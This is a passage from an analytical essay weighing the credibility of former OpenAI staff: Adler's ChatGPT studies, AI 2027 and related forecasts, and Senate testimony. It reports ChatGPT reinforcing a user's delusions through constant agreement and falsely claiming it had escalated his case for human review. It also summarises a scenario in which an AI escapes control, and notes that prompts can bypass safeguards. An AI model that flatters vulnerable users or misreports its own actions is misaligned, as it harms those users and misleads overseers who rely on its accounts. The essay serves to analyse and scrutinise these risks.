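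The $10 figure is a good example of working knowledge that reveals no secrets. Someone who has run such tests knows that this one costs almost nothing, while outsiders might have assumed that OpenAI skipped it because of the expense. The low price makes the omission look more like a failure of attention. But the figure excludes the staff needed to write the questions and interpret the answers, and it doesn't show whether anyone had the authority to delay the update if the results were bad. These may well have been bigger obstacles than the price of running the test.

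Adler described his results as "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". Anyone with a few dollars can run a similar test on the current model, so readers do not have to take his word for this as they would with a resignation statement. The original update is harder to check because OpenAI withdrew it.

Short tests show only how a model answers one question, but the people who were harmed most had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can become less reliable in long conversations.

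### The Allan Brooks conversations

Adler's next major piece examined a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him, and ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. The exchange took more than 300 hours and ran to over a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Spread over a month, that is about ten hours a day. Brooks finally broke free of these beliefs with the help of a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

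The New York Times had already told Brooks's story. With his permission, Adler went through the full transcript and ran ChatGPT's messages through a set of classifiers, which automatically label text for signs that a chatbot is reinforcing a delusion. OpenAI had developed the classifiers earlier in 2025 for research with MIT and released them to the public. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

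Adler concluded that the warning signs would have been there "if someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built". He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The first statement follows from his results, but the second describes how OpenAI's systems worked in 2025, after he had left. He may have inferred it because nobody intervened. Landymore says only that OpenAI had not announced any use of the classifiers.

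The percentages would also mean more if compared with the tools' results for ordinary conversations. A chatbot helping somebody plan a holiday will agree with nearly everything they say, and a classifier might label much of that as unwavering agreement. On their own, the percentages don't show whether the tools could have picked Brooks out. OpenAI is in the best position to collect the results for ordinary conversations.

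Scale makes this harder. An article from Santa Clara University discusses OpenAI's late October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people a week, showed signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found every one of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of everybody else, it would also flag about 8 million healthy users, so only about one flagged user in fifteen would be in trouble. No company could have staff read all those conversations, and most of the users would resent it. But this objection doesn't apply to some of Adler's suggestions. For example, a gentle prompt to end a long chat and start a new one takes little effort and doesn't harm a person who didn't need it.

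Near the end of the transcript, Brooks realised what had happened and demanded that ChatGPT report itself. ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI and that people there would review it as a serious incident. These assurances were false, because ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability. But the chatbot was so insistent that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added it since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. His inside knowledge was less than a year old and already not quite reliable, but it helped him identify which claim to check. Being known to OpenAI may also have helped him get an answer. Brooks wrote to the company's support team several times, described the psychological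 harm in detail, and received generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

Adler thought support staff should have passed the case on to the company's Trust & Safety team. He drew on his experience of how a company divides up such work, but his evidence was Brooks's own correspondence, which Brooks was free to share. When Nolan asked OpenAI about the findings, a spokesperson said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since worked with mental health experts to improve its responses to people in distress, strengthened its safeguards and begun to encourage breaks in long sessions. In the reply Nolan quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute Adler's account of the false reports or of the support team.

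### The New York Times article on erotica

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now "mitigated" those problems. Two weeks later, Adler published an article in the New York Times asking the company to prove that it had done so.

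He began with a story from his time at OpenAI. In the spring of 2021, he wrote, his product safety team discovered that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Either the player or the AI might start these fantasies. One analysis found that more than 30% of the players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

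The press had covered most of this at the time, though it reads like a disclosure. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) named the game, AI Dungeon, and its maker, the Utah start-up Latitude. The 30% figure almost certainly comes from *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a report by an outside security researcher who had found a way to read players' private stories. The report gives the share as 31.4% and uses the words "explicitly lewd". VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported the share as about a third.

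| Detail in Adler's article | Press coverage in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A customer's role-playing game ran into a crisis over sexual content | Wired named the game and the company |
| Some of the content involved children | OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found this |
| The AI sometimes started it | Wired reported players' complaints |
| More than 30% of conversations were "explicitly lewd" | Wired and VICE both reported the researcher's estimate |
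| OpenAI debated for months before it banned erotica | Neither mentions it |
| Users' emotional attachment to chatbots was the real concern | Neither mentions it |

The 31.4% figure comes from a researcher's analysis of 188,000 stories created over four days in April 2021. The researcher used only what players typed, not the AI's replies, and counted a story as explicit if a player had used at least one word that has only a sexual meaning. Because the word list was incomplete, the researcher considered the figure a minimum. It is a share of stories, not of players, and it covers every kind of explicit content. Adler mentions it straight after the children and the abductions, so a hurried reader might think that a third of the conversations involved crimes, which the analysis did not measure.

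In some ways the old coverage is more critical of OpenAI than Adler's article is. Wired reported that OpenAI made most customers filter out sexual content but had exempted Latitude, and that OpenAI had used AI Dungeon in its marketing. The problem was also known before Adler's team found it, because players had posted online from the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account by the game's makers, says that community members found unsafe material in the data used to fine-tune the game's model. That helps explain how the AI could have introduced such scenes without a player asking for them.

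Adler did not name the customer, although the name had been public for more than four years. He also relied on an outsider's count, even though OpenAI's own monitoring had uncovered the problem. Both choices look like caution about his confidentiality agreement. If so, readers lost little, because the public count supported his point just as well.

Adler's article gives new information about his team's motives. He wrote that erotica itself was not the problem. The team worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and about the effect of volatile sexual conversations on people with poor mental health. It had no tools to manage this safely, so it decided erotica would have to wait. In 2021 Altman had talked to Wired only about the sexual content involving children. If Adler remembers the debate correctly, OpenAI's staff had identified emotional dependence as a danger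 four years before it became a public scandal. That matters more than the lurid details at the start of the article, but readers can't check it without OpenAI's internal records.

Adler challenged Altman to show that OpenAI could now protect vulnerable users before it lifted its ban on erotica, since it had imposed the ban because it lacked the means to protect them. He proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do with other kinds of safety data.

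OpenAI had released its estimates of psychosis and suicidal thoughts among users the day before Adler's article appeared. He called this a small step and pointed out that the company had left out figures for earlier periods, without which readers can't tell whether a rate of 0.07% was rising or falling. He had warned more generally in his newsletter, which Santa Clara University quotes, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A quarterly report would partly solve this, since a company that has committed to a schedule can't publish only in good quarters, though it could still choose what to count.

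Adler's article does not discuss users' objections to having their conversations counted. When Latitude began reviewing private stories in 2021 to comply with OpenAI's policy, its players protested. Some told VICE that they felt exposed because they used the game to work through sexual abuse or desires they could not share with a partner. The automatic filter also made mistakes, such as warning a player who mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude stopped manual review that August. Other companies avoid the problem by not monitoring conversations. Cardinell, who spoke to Fortune (2025) about the companion chatbot Nomi, would not guess how many of its users had erotic conversations, because "we're not monitoring user conversations like that". Adler's reports would require companies to measure something that many of their customers want them to leave alone, though using software to calculate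 totals would intrude much less than having an employee read the chats.

Some people inside OpenAI also opposed the plan for adult content, including the safety executive whose disputed dismissal became public in February 2026. Adler kept campaigning for outside checks. Reletter's early 2026 listing of recent issues of his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, includes one titled "Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework".

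## Forecasts by former lab staff

A forecast can draw on inside knowledge without disclosing it. Suppose public trends point to AGI in 2031, but a researcher has seen unpublished results that make an earlier date seem more likely. After leaving the lab, the researcher can publish a forecast of 2028, because the date reveals nothing about the results. But readers can't tell whether the three-year difference came from the results or from the researcher's temperament. OpenAI's exit papers listed forecasts as protected information, but that presumably meant the company's own projections, not a former employee's personal estimate.

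Readers can eventually check whether a forecast was right, which is rarely possible with a complaint about safety culture. Two forecasts by former OpenAI staff became widely known. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released a scenario in April 2025.

### Aschenbrenner's argument and his sources

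In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power behind the leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, added about as much again. Together they made about one order of magnitude a year, or a ten-thousandfold increase over four years. He also counted "unhobbling", meaning improvements such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he expected the same trends to produce another jump of that size by 2027.

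Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research, and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress (five orders of magnitude at the old rate) into a year or less, producing AI far beyond human ability. He expected trillions of dollars of spending on chips, data centres and power. He thought controlling superhuman AI was a solvable but unsolved problem. He also expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

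The comparison with schoolchildren is the argument's weak point, because the trends measure what goes into a model but don't show how much a ten-thousandfold increase in those inputs improves its abilities. Even if every number is right, the next jump might not produce a system that can replace AI researchers. The government project, predicted by 2028, has not yet appeared. In November 2026, requirements for outside audits were still developing slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

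Aschenbrenner wrote that, although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in the essays came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field "or SF-gossip". Gossip in San Francisco can be inside information that nobody can trace to a particular company. He thanked Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Collin Burns, among others, for formative discussions, and all three had worked at OpenAI. Axios warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that the essays relied on a lot of speculation, but recommended them as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. That is a fair description of their value as disclosure, because Aschenbrenner told outsiders what people at the labs were saying to one another, for example that boardroom plans for computing clusters had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion and then to trillions.

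The essays offered less on at least one technical question, whether a shortage of data would stop the trend. Leading models had already trained on most of the good text on the internet. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that any ideas for getting round the shortage would be valuable and proprietary, so outsiders wouldn't know about them. It instead cites a public guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that data would not be a barrier. Aschenbrenner may have known more, but perhaps not, since he had worked on alignment.

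The claim that leading labs "treat security as an afterthought" sounds the most like it came from experience. William Saunders's testimony three months later about security holes at OpenAI made it much easier to believe. But both men had worked on the same team at OpenAI, and their experience there is little evidence of how Google DeepMind or Anthropic handles security.

### Aschenbrenner's financial interest

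In the month the essays appeared, Axios already described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an AGI-focused investment firm. The aggregator Longterm Wiki identifies him as the founder of Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund named after the essays. Investors in chip makers or power companies gain when other people come to expect enormous demand for chips and power, even if AGI never arrives, provided they sell in time. A famous essay also attracts clients. Aschenbrenner therefore had a reason to choose an early date and to sound sure of it.

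Betting on a forecast is only partial evidence that a hedge fund manager believes it, because managers usually earn fees from other people's money whether or not the bet pays off. A successful fund wouldn't prove its manager right about AGI either, since demand for chips can soar without AGI.

His financial interest also doesn't explain everything he wrote. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner contradicted himself when he said he "almost" always opposed heavy government involvement in industry, then soon called for what Dubach considers the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. But an investor in AI companies would normally play down the chance that the state will absorb them, although a state project would still need to buy chips. Readers can check Aschenbrenner's trend lines against public data, whatever he owns, but the gossip calls for more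 caution because they can't check it.

### A month-by-month scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story instead of defending a single estimate. They say it draws on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback, "experience at OpenAI" and earlier successful forecasts. The story centers on OpenBrain, a company they invented to avoid singling out a real one.

The plot depends on AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario's first half, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, runs as follows:

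1. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
2. By early 2026 the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.
3. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps it for internal research and tells few people what it can do.
4. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2.

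In the scenario, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task during the rest of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

*AI 2027* uses the term "progress multiplier" for how much AI speeds up AI research. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress, with more computing power accounting for the rest. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter. *AI 2027* also predicts diminishing returns. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days.

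The title *AI 2027* makes the authors sound surer of the date than they were. They later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for readability, announced it in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

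Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. A story with twenty independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of getting them all right. It makes more sense to judge a detailed forecast by how fast the world is moving along roughly the path it describes, which is how the authors graded themselves.

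### How the authors graded themselves

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
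| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was the least accurate in the table. The score rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the forecast 13 points.

At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario set at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would happen after about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), in December 2027. Events set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

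The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters averaged by category, which gave a lower result than a plain average of all 15 predictions (75%) or their median (84%). Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where the forecast did well. The forecasters also admitted an error in a chart they had shared in 2025 of METR's time horizons, which measure AI by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty chart showed, but 104% as fast as in one of the model runs that matched the scenario.

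The qualitative grades deserve less trust because the forecasters decided for themselves what counted as "fairly accurate". They acknowledged that one passage, on how labs train a model's personality, was already true when they wrote it.

The scenario's most revealing mistake was to overestimate how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. AI Futures Project conceded this in a reply to a reader, saying that the real speed-up reached about the estimated level only late in the year. The scenario came out before METR released a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the very low score for this speed-up came mostly from the lower starting estimate, and that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast.

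### The updates of 2026

In December 2025, the team's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, partly because it assumed AI would help less along the way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved that forecast more than a year earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also become dissatisfied with using METR's time horizons for forecasting, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation. Their preferred new method estimates how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers, then extrapolates the amount above 1. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would work twice as fast after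 six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

METR then reported from inside Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

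| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| Before METR's report | AI that can replace a lab's human researchers | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | AI that can replace a lab's human researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

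All the authors now thought that AI able to replace a lab's researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. Their methods gave arrival dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They warned that they had written the post in a hurry and could not yet explain why their model had been so wrong.

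These are large changes to base on one report, especially since Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Data from other labs give a better reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses information from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the scenario projected, and that at OpenAI the shortfall grew between June and October 2026. He says little about Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, and METR's doubling refers to well-specified tasks, so both findings could be true. If so, the forecast for 2027 depends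 on whether skill at well-specified tasks soon carries over to messy ones, which METR's doubling does not show.

### Whether working at OpenAI made the forecasts better

Kokotajlo wrote the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026) says he was working there in 2022 on forecasts and tests for dangerous abilities. Alexander considered the 2021 post astonishingly accurate, with some exceptions. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. AI also beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda failed to appear. Alexander was promoting a new forecast by Kokotajlo, so he was hardly neutral. It's also unclear how unusual the predictions were among people who followed AI closely in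 2021.

Lifland's forecasts can be compared with Kokotajlo's because he had worked on AI robustness and competitive forecasting, and his biography mentions no job at a frontier lab. His dates were consistently later than Kokotajlo's until November, when both men moved to 2027. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Kokotajlo, who had the most inside experience, therefore had the shortest timelines. If AI does automate research in 2027, his forecasts will have been more accurate for most of the year.

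Even that wouldn't show that inside experience helped. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo was forecasting rapid progress before he went there. He and Lifland also share models and evidence, so their forecasts are not independent. None of the milestones in the table has arrived yet, so a date revised from 2030 to 2027 could still turn out to be less accurate than the original.

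A survey of a larger group of forecasters provides a rough benchmark for 2025. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by December, and the actual score was 81%, so they were too optimistic as well. They did much worse than the scenario on AI companies' combined revenue, which they underestimated by about half. But a survey about one year's scores and revenue is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the date, because they disagree about how much the scores mean for real work. The scenario misjudged what scores meant for real work in early 2025, when Kokotajlo had been out of the lab for a year, although lab experience ought to help most with that question.

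The parts of the scenario that describe life inside a lab offer a more direct test. The scenario doesn't identify which passages come from Kokotajlo's experience, but four claims concern things he could have seen at work.

AI 2027 predicts that OpenBrain, its fictional leading lab, will keep its best model for its own research. Kokotajlo was at OpenAI during at least part of the seven months when it had GPT-4 and the public did not. Early in 2026, one reader of the authors' grading thought this prediction had turned out badly, because customers seemed to get the best coding models within about a month. By November, after Anthropic had restricted Mythos and METR had described three unreleased models, the prediction looked much more accurate. An outsider could have made the same guess, though, since the delay before GPT-4's release was public knowledge.

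AI 2027 also gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, which turned out to be too long. Kokotajlo's experience may have misled him here, because OpenAI looked well ahead for much of the time he worked there. His experience also didn't keep AI 2027 from overestimating how much AI was helping researchers.

The last claim concerns security. The scenario puts OpenBrain in early 2026 at level two on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, meaning it is secure only against low-priority attacks by capable hackers. That is consistent with what Aschenbrenner and Saunders wrote about earlier years, but outsiders cannot check it for 2026.

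One of these claims has held up, two were wrong and one is unresolved. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they don't suggest that two years at OpenAI gave Kokotajlo much of an advantage by 2025. New access mattered more, since METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic changed his forecast more than anything he had learned at OpenAI, and changed Lifland's even more.

### Whether former staff keep their employer's assumptions

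SE Gyges, a blogger who criticised the scenario in 2025, thinks experience at OpenAI made the forecast worse. On this view, someone who quits over safety disagrees with the company about one serious matter but may still share most of its other beliefs. These include the beliefs that computing power decides who wins, that high benchmark scores will lead to useful research, and that a lab would be safe enough if managers listened a little more to their safety staff.

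The plot partly supports this. OpenBrain's American competitors hardly matter, and in the slower ending the president shuts down the five trailing American companies' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Chinese AI never shares its makers' goals, while the American one might, so making AI safe and beating China become nearly the same goal. SE Gyges argues that readers took the story as a warning about China, whatever its authors intended. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

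Defenders of the scenario answered that its writers had called it a prediction, not a recommendation, and had said they hoped it would not come true. OpenBrain could stand for a company other than OpenAI, and in the ending where the race continues, it builds an AI that nobody controls, which would be poor publicity for OpenAI. One defender also thought it a success that a vice president was discussing a pause at all, after a decade in which Washington had seen technology as a contest with China.

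The predictions whose dates have passed partly support SE Gyges. Overestimating the leading company's advantage is a mistake one would expect from a former employee. But only one of the five authors lists OpenAI in his biography. The other four, including a blogger and a Harvard student, accepted the same assumptions, so the assumptions probably come from the wider group of people who forecast AI progress rather than from the company. That doesn't make them more reliable. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and a belief that everyone in it shares may never be seriously challenged there.

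The complaint that Kokotajlo wanted only minor changes at OpenAI now looks wrong. According to Sözcü, his team's later plan, *AI 2040*, would use international rules to delay superintelligence until 2040 and open data centres and model training to outside scientists and auditors. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo has moved far from his former employer on this question, though he still expects computing power and automated research to lead to superintelligence, much as people at OpenAI do. The complaint fits Aschenbrenner better, since he wanted the United States to win the race and mainly proposed protecting the labs' secrets and building on a far larger scale.

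## Testimony to Congress and statements in court

Witnesses have less control over what they discuss than essay writers, who can choose their subjects and leave out anything a lawyer might object to. At a Senate hearing, the senators choose the questions and often ask about their own bills. In a civil trial, lawyers first ask their own side's witnesses for facts that help the client. The opposing lawyers then cross-examine those witnesses, looking for mistakes, bias or admissions.

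Witnesses normally swear to tell the truth. In the United States, it is a crime to lie under oath about anything that matters to the proceedings, so a specific factual claim deserves more trust in sworn testimony than in an essay. The oath adds less to an opinion, because a prosecutor could hardly prove that a witness didn't believe it, and it doesn't protect against honest mistakes.

American law generally protects witnesses from defamation suits over relevant statements they make in court or before a legislature. This protection, called privilege, has limited value for former lab staff because their true statements may still breach a confidentiality agreement, and privilege is less certain to stop a company from suing over a broken contract. A subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or produce documents, helps them more. A private contract is not normally an excuse for disobeying a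 subpoena, although a judge can keep trade secrets out of the public record. Witnesses before Congress sometimes ask for a "friendly" subpoena because being compelled to testify is safer than volunteering.

### Saunders's written testimony, claim by claim

William Saunders and three other former insiders testified, apparently voluntarily, to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. Senator Josh Hawley thanked them "for being willing to speak up", and Helen Toner offered to answer as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

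Seven months earlier, Saunders had resigned without publicly giving a reason. His statement to the senators was short, and most of it consisted of judgements or of things already public:

| Claim | Kind | Grounds he gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new o1 model reached gold-medal standard in a computer science competition | Already public | OpenAI's announcement |
| o1 can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat | Already public | None |
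| AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Judgement | o1's progress |
| OpenAI repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour | Judgement | None |
| OpenAI may miss dangerous abilities in future systems | Judgement | Its record on testing |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Specific fact | His own access at OpenAI |
| Nobody knows how to keep AGI safe and under control | Already public | The limits of current training methods |
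| Superalignment worked out its methods as it went along | Working knowledge | His time on the team |
| Superalignment's leaders resigned after struggling to get resources | Confirmation | None |
| OpenAI may not be ready in time | Judgement | Other employees who resigned had the same doubt |
| OpenAI will not make responsible decisions about AGI by itself | Judgement | None |

OpenAI had already published the result behind Saunders's claim about biological threats. In the system card for o1, released five days before the hearing, the company wrote that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it rated the risk as medium. It added that the risk was limited because such experts already knew a great deal, a qualification Saunders left out. By Buck's count, OpenAI already had o1 during Saunders's last months there, but his sentence follows the published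 wording so closely that he needed no inside knowledge for it.

Saunders's claim about GPT-4 is far more valuable. He testified that for long periods "hundreds" of engineers could have bypassed access controls, which limit the files each employee can open. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in about August 2022, seven months before releasing the model in March 2023, and Saunders left in February 2024. At least one of those periods must have overlapped with the eighteen months between the end of that run and his departure. OpenAI had only 770 employees in November 2023, so hundreds of engineers would have been a large share of its technical staff.

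A foreign intelligence service would have needed to recruit, blackmail or hack only one of several hundred people to steal a model, though Saunders did not claim that anybody had stolen one or that an outsider could have done so directly. He did not explain how the weaknesses worked. Doing so would have been a clearer breach of confidentiality and might have helped a thief if similar weaknesses remained.

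According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said "employees" when he read his statement aloud, where the written version has "engineers". "Employees" would include more people, but the transcript contains many small errors, so the written version is safer to rely on.

No senator asked him when the weaknesses had existed, who had known about them or whether OpenAI had fixed them. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a careful account by someone who attended the hearing, does not mention them. It focuses on the witnesses' recommendations, such as whistleblower protection and independent testing, which Congress can act on more easily than a security hole from an unspecified year.

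### What Saunders added under questioning

Saunders answered five questions, all from the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal. The other senators mostly asked about other subjects. John Kennedy asked how companies could label AI-generated content, and Amy Klobuchar asked about compensation for journalists and fake election material. Marsha Blackburn began by addressing Saunders, then asked Toner about Meta's use of British users' posts.

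Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for better safety features or for getting to market first. Saunders replied that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity". The company was reluctant to adopt security measures that gave its researchers extra work or slowed them down. This may explain why the weaknesses around GPT-4 lasted, since tighter access controls would have inconvenienced the researchers, whose time the company valued most.

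He then said that OpenAI often told customers it would ship a product by a certain date, and only afterwards settled how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". His written statement had mostly lacked such details of how the company worked. Outsiders can see the release date and read the safety report, but they can't tell whether the company set the date before planning the safety work. Saunders did not name a product, so nobody could check the claim against a particular launch. He had left before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so he must have been describing earlier launches.

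Blumenthal also read out part of Jan Leike's resignation thread and asked whether the witnesses agreed with it. Leike had managed Saunders for much of Saunders's time at OpenAI. Saunders thought Leike meant that the company was not ready for models that could help a novice create a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to secure such a model against theft before it knew what the model could do. It would then need a way to let ordinary customers use the model without helping the few who wanted a weapon, although people could still bypass every existing system's safeguards with the right prompts. This is one colleague's interpretation, but it supplies some of the detail that Leike left out.

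Saunders confirmed under oath what Vox had reported in May about OpenAI's exit agreements. He also told the senators that employees who saw problems needed to know who in government they could talk to.

The last question was about when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He was estimating the chance that someone would build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, not the chance that a catastrophe would happen. His remark about his colleagues is only loose confirmation, because he did not say how many of them gave such numbers or how senior they were.

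The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists no current OpenAI employee among its witnesses, and nobody at the hearing spoke for the company. Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving". The closest thing to a defence was Sam Altman's testimony to the subcommittee at an earlier hearing, which Hawley read out. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and put robust monitoring in place.

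### What Toner, Mitchell and Harris added

Hawley asked Toner whether Altman's description was accurate. She said it could be, but that it left open how much testing was enough and who decided. A company could truthfully say it had tested a product whether it involved its safety staff when it first conceived the product or handed them the finished version a couple of weeks before launch. Toner added that she was not referring to specific incidents at OpenAI, but her hypothetical late handover closely resembles Saunders's description of how OpenAI scheduled launches.

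Unlike him, she had sat on OpenAI's board, until November 2023, and had never worked on its models. She was also more open about her duty of confidentiality. When Blumenthal asked what had taught her how fragile internal safeguards are, she said there had now been enough press reports to illustrate the point, and gave two examples from them. In the first, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve launches, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. The second was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. Some people at OpenAI later said they had been unable to carry out the company's safety commitments in full.

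Toner's use of press reports shows how a witness can confirm something without formally disclosing it. Because a former director chose these two stories to explain her own experience, readers learn that the stories are probably fair and that she considered them typical. She had a direct view only of the first, because GPT-4o came out six months after she left the board.

She was also more guarded than Saunders about whether OpenAI was doing enough. She said it depended on how fast AI progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were not.

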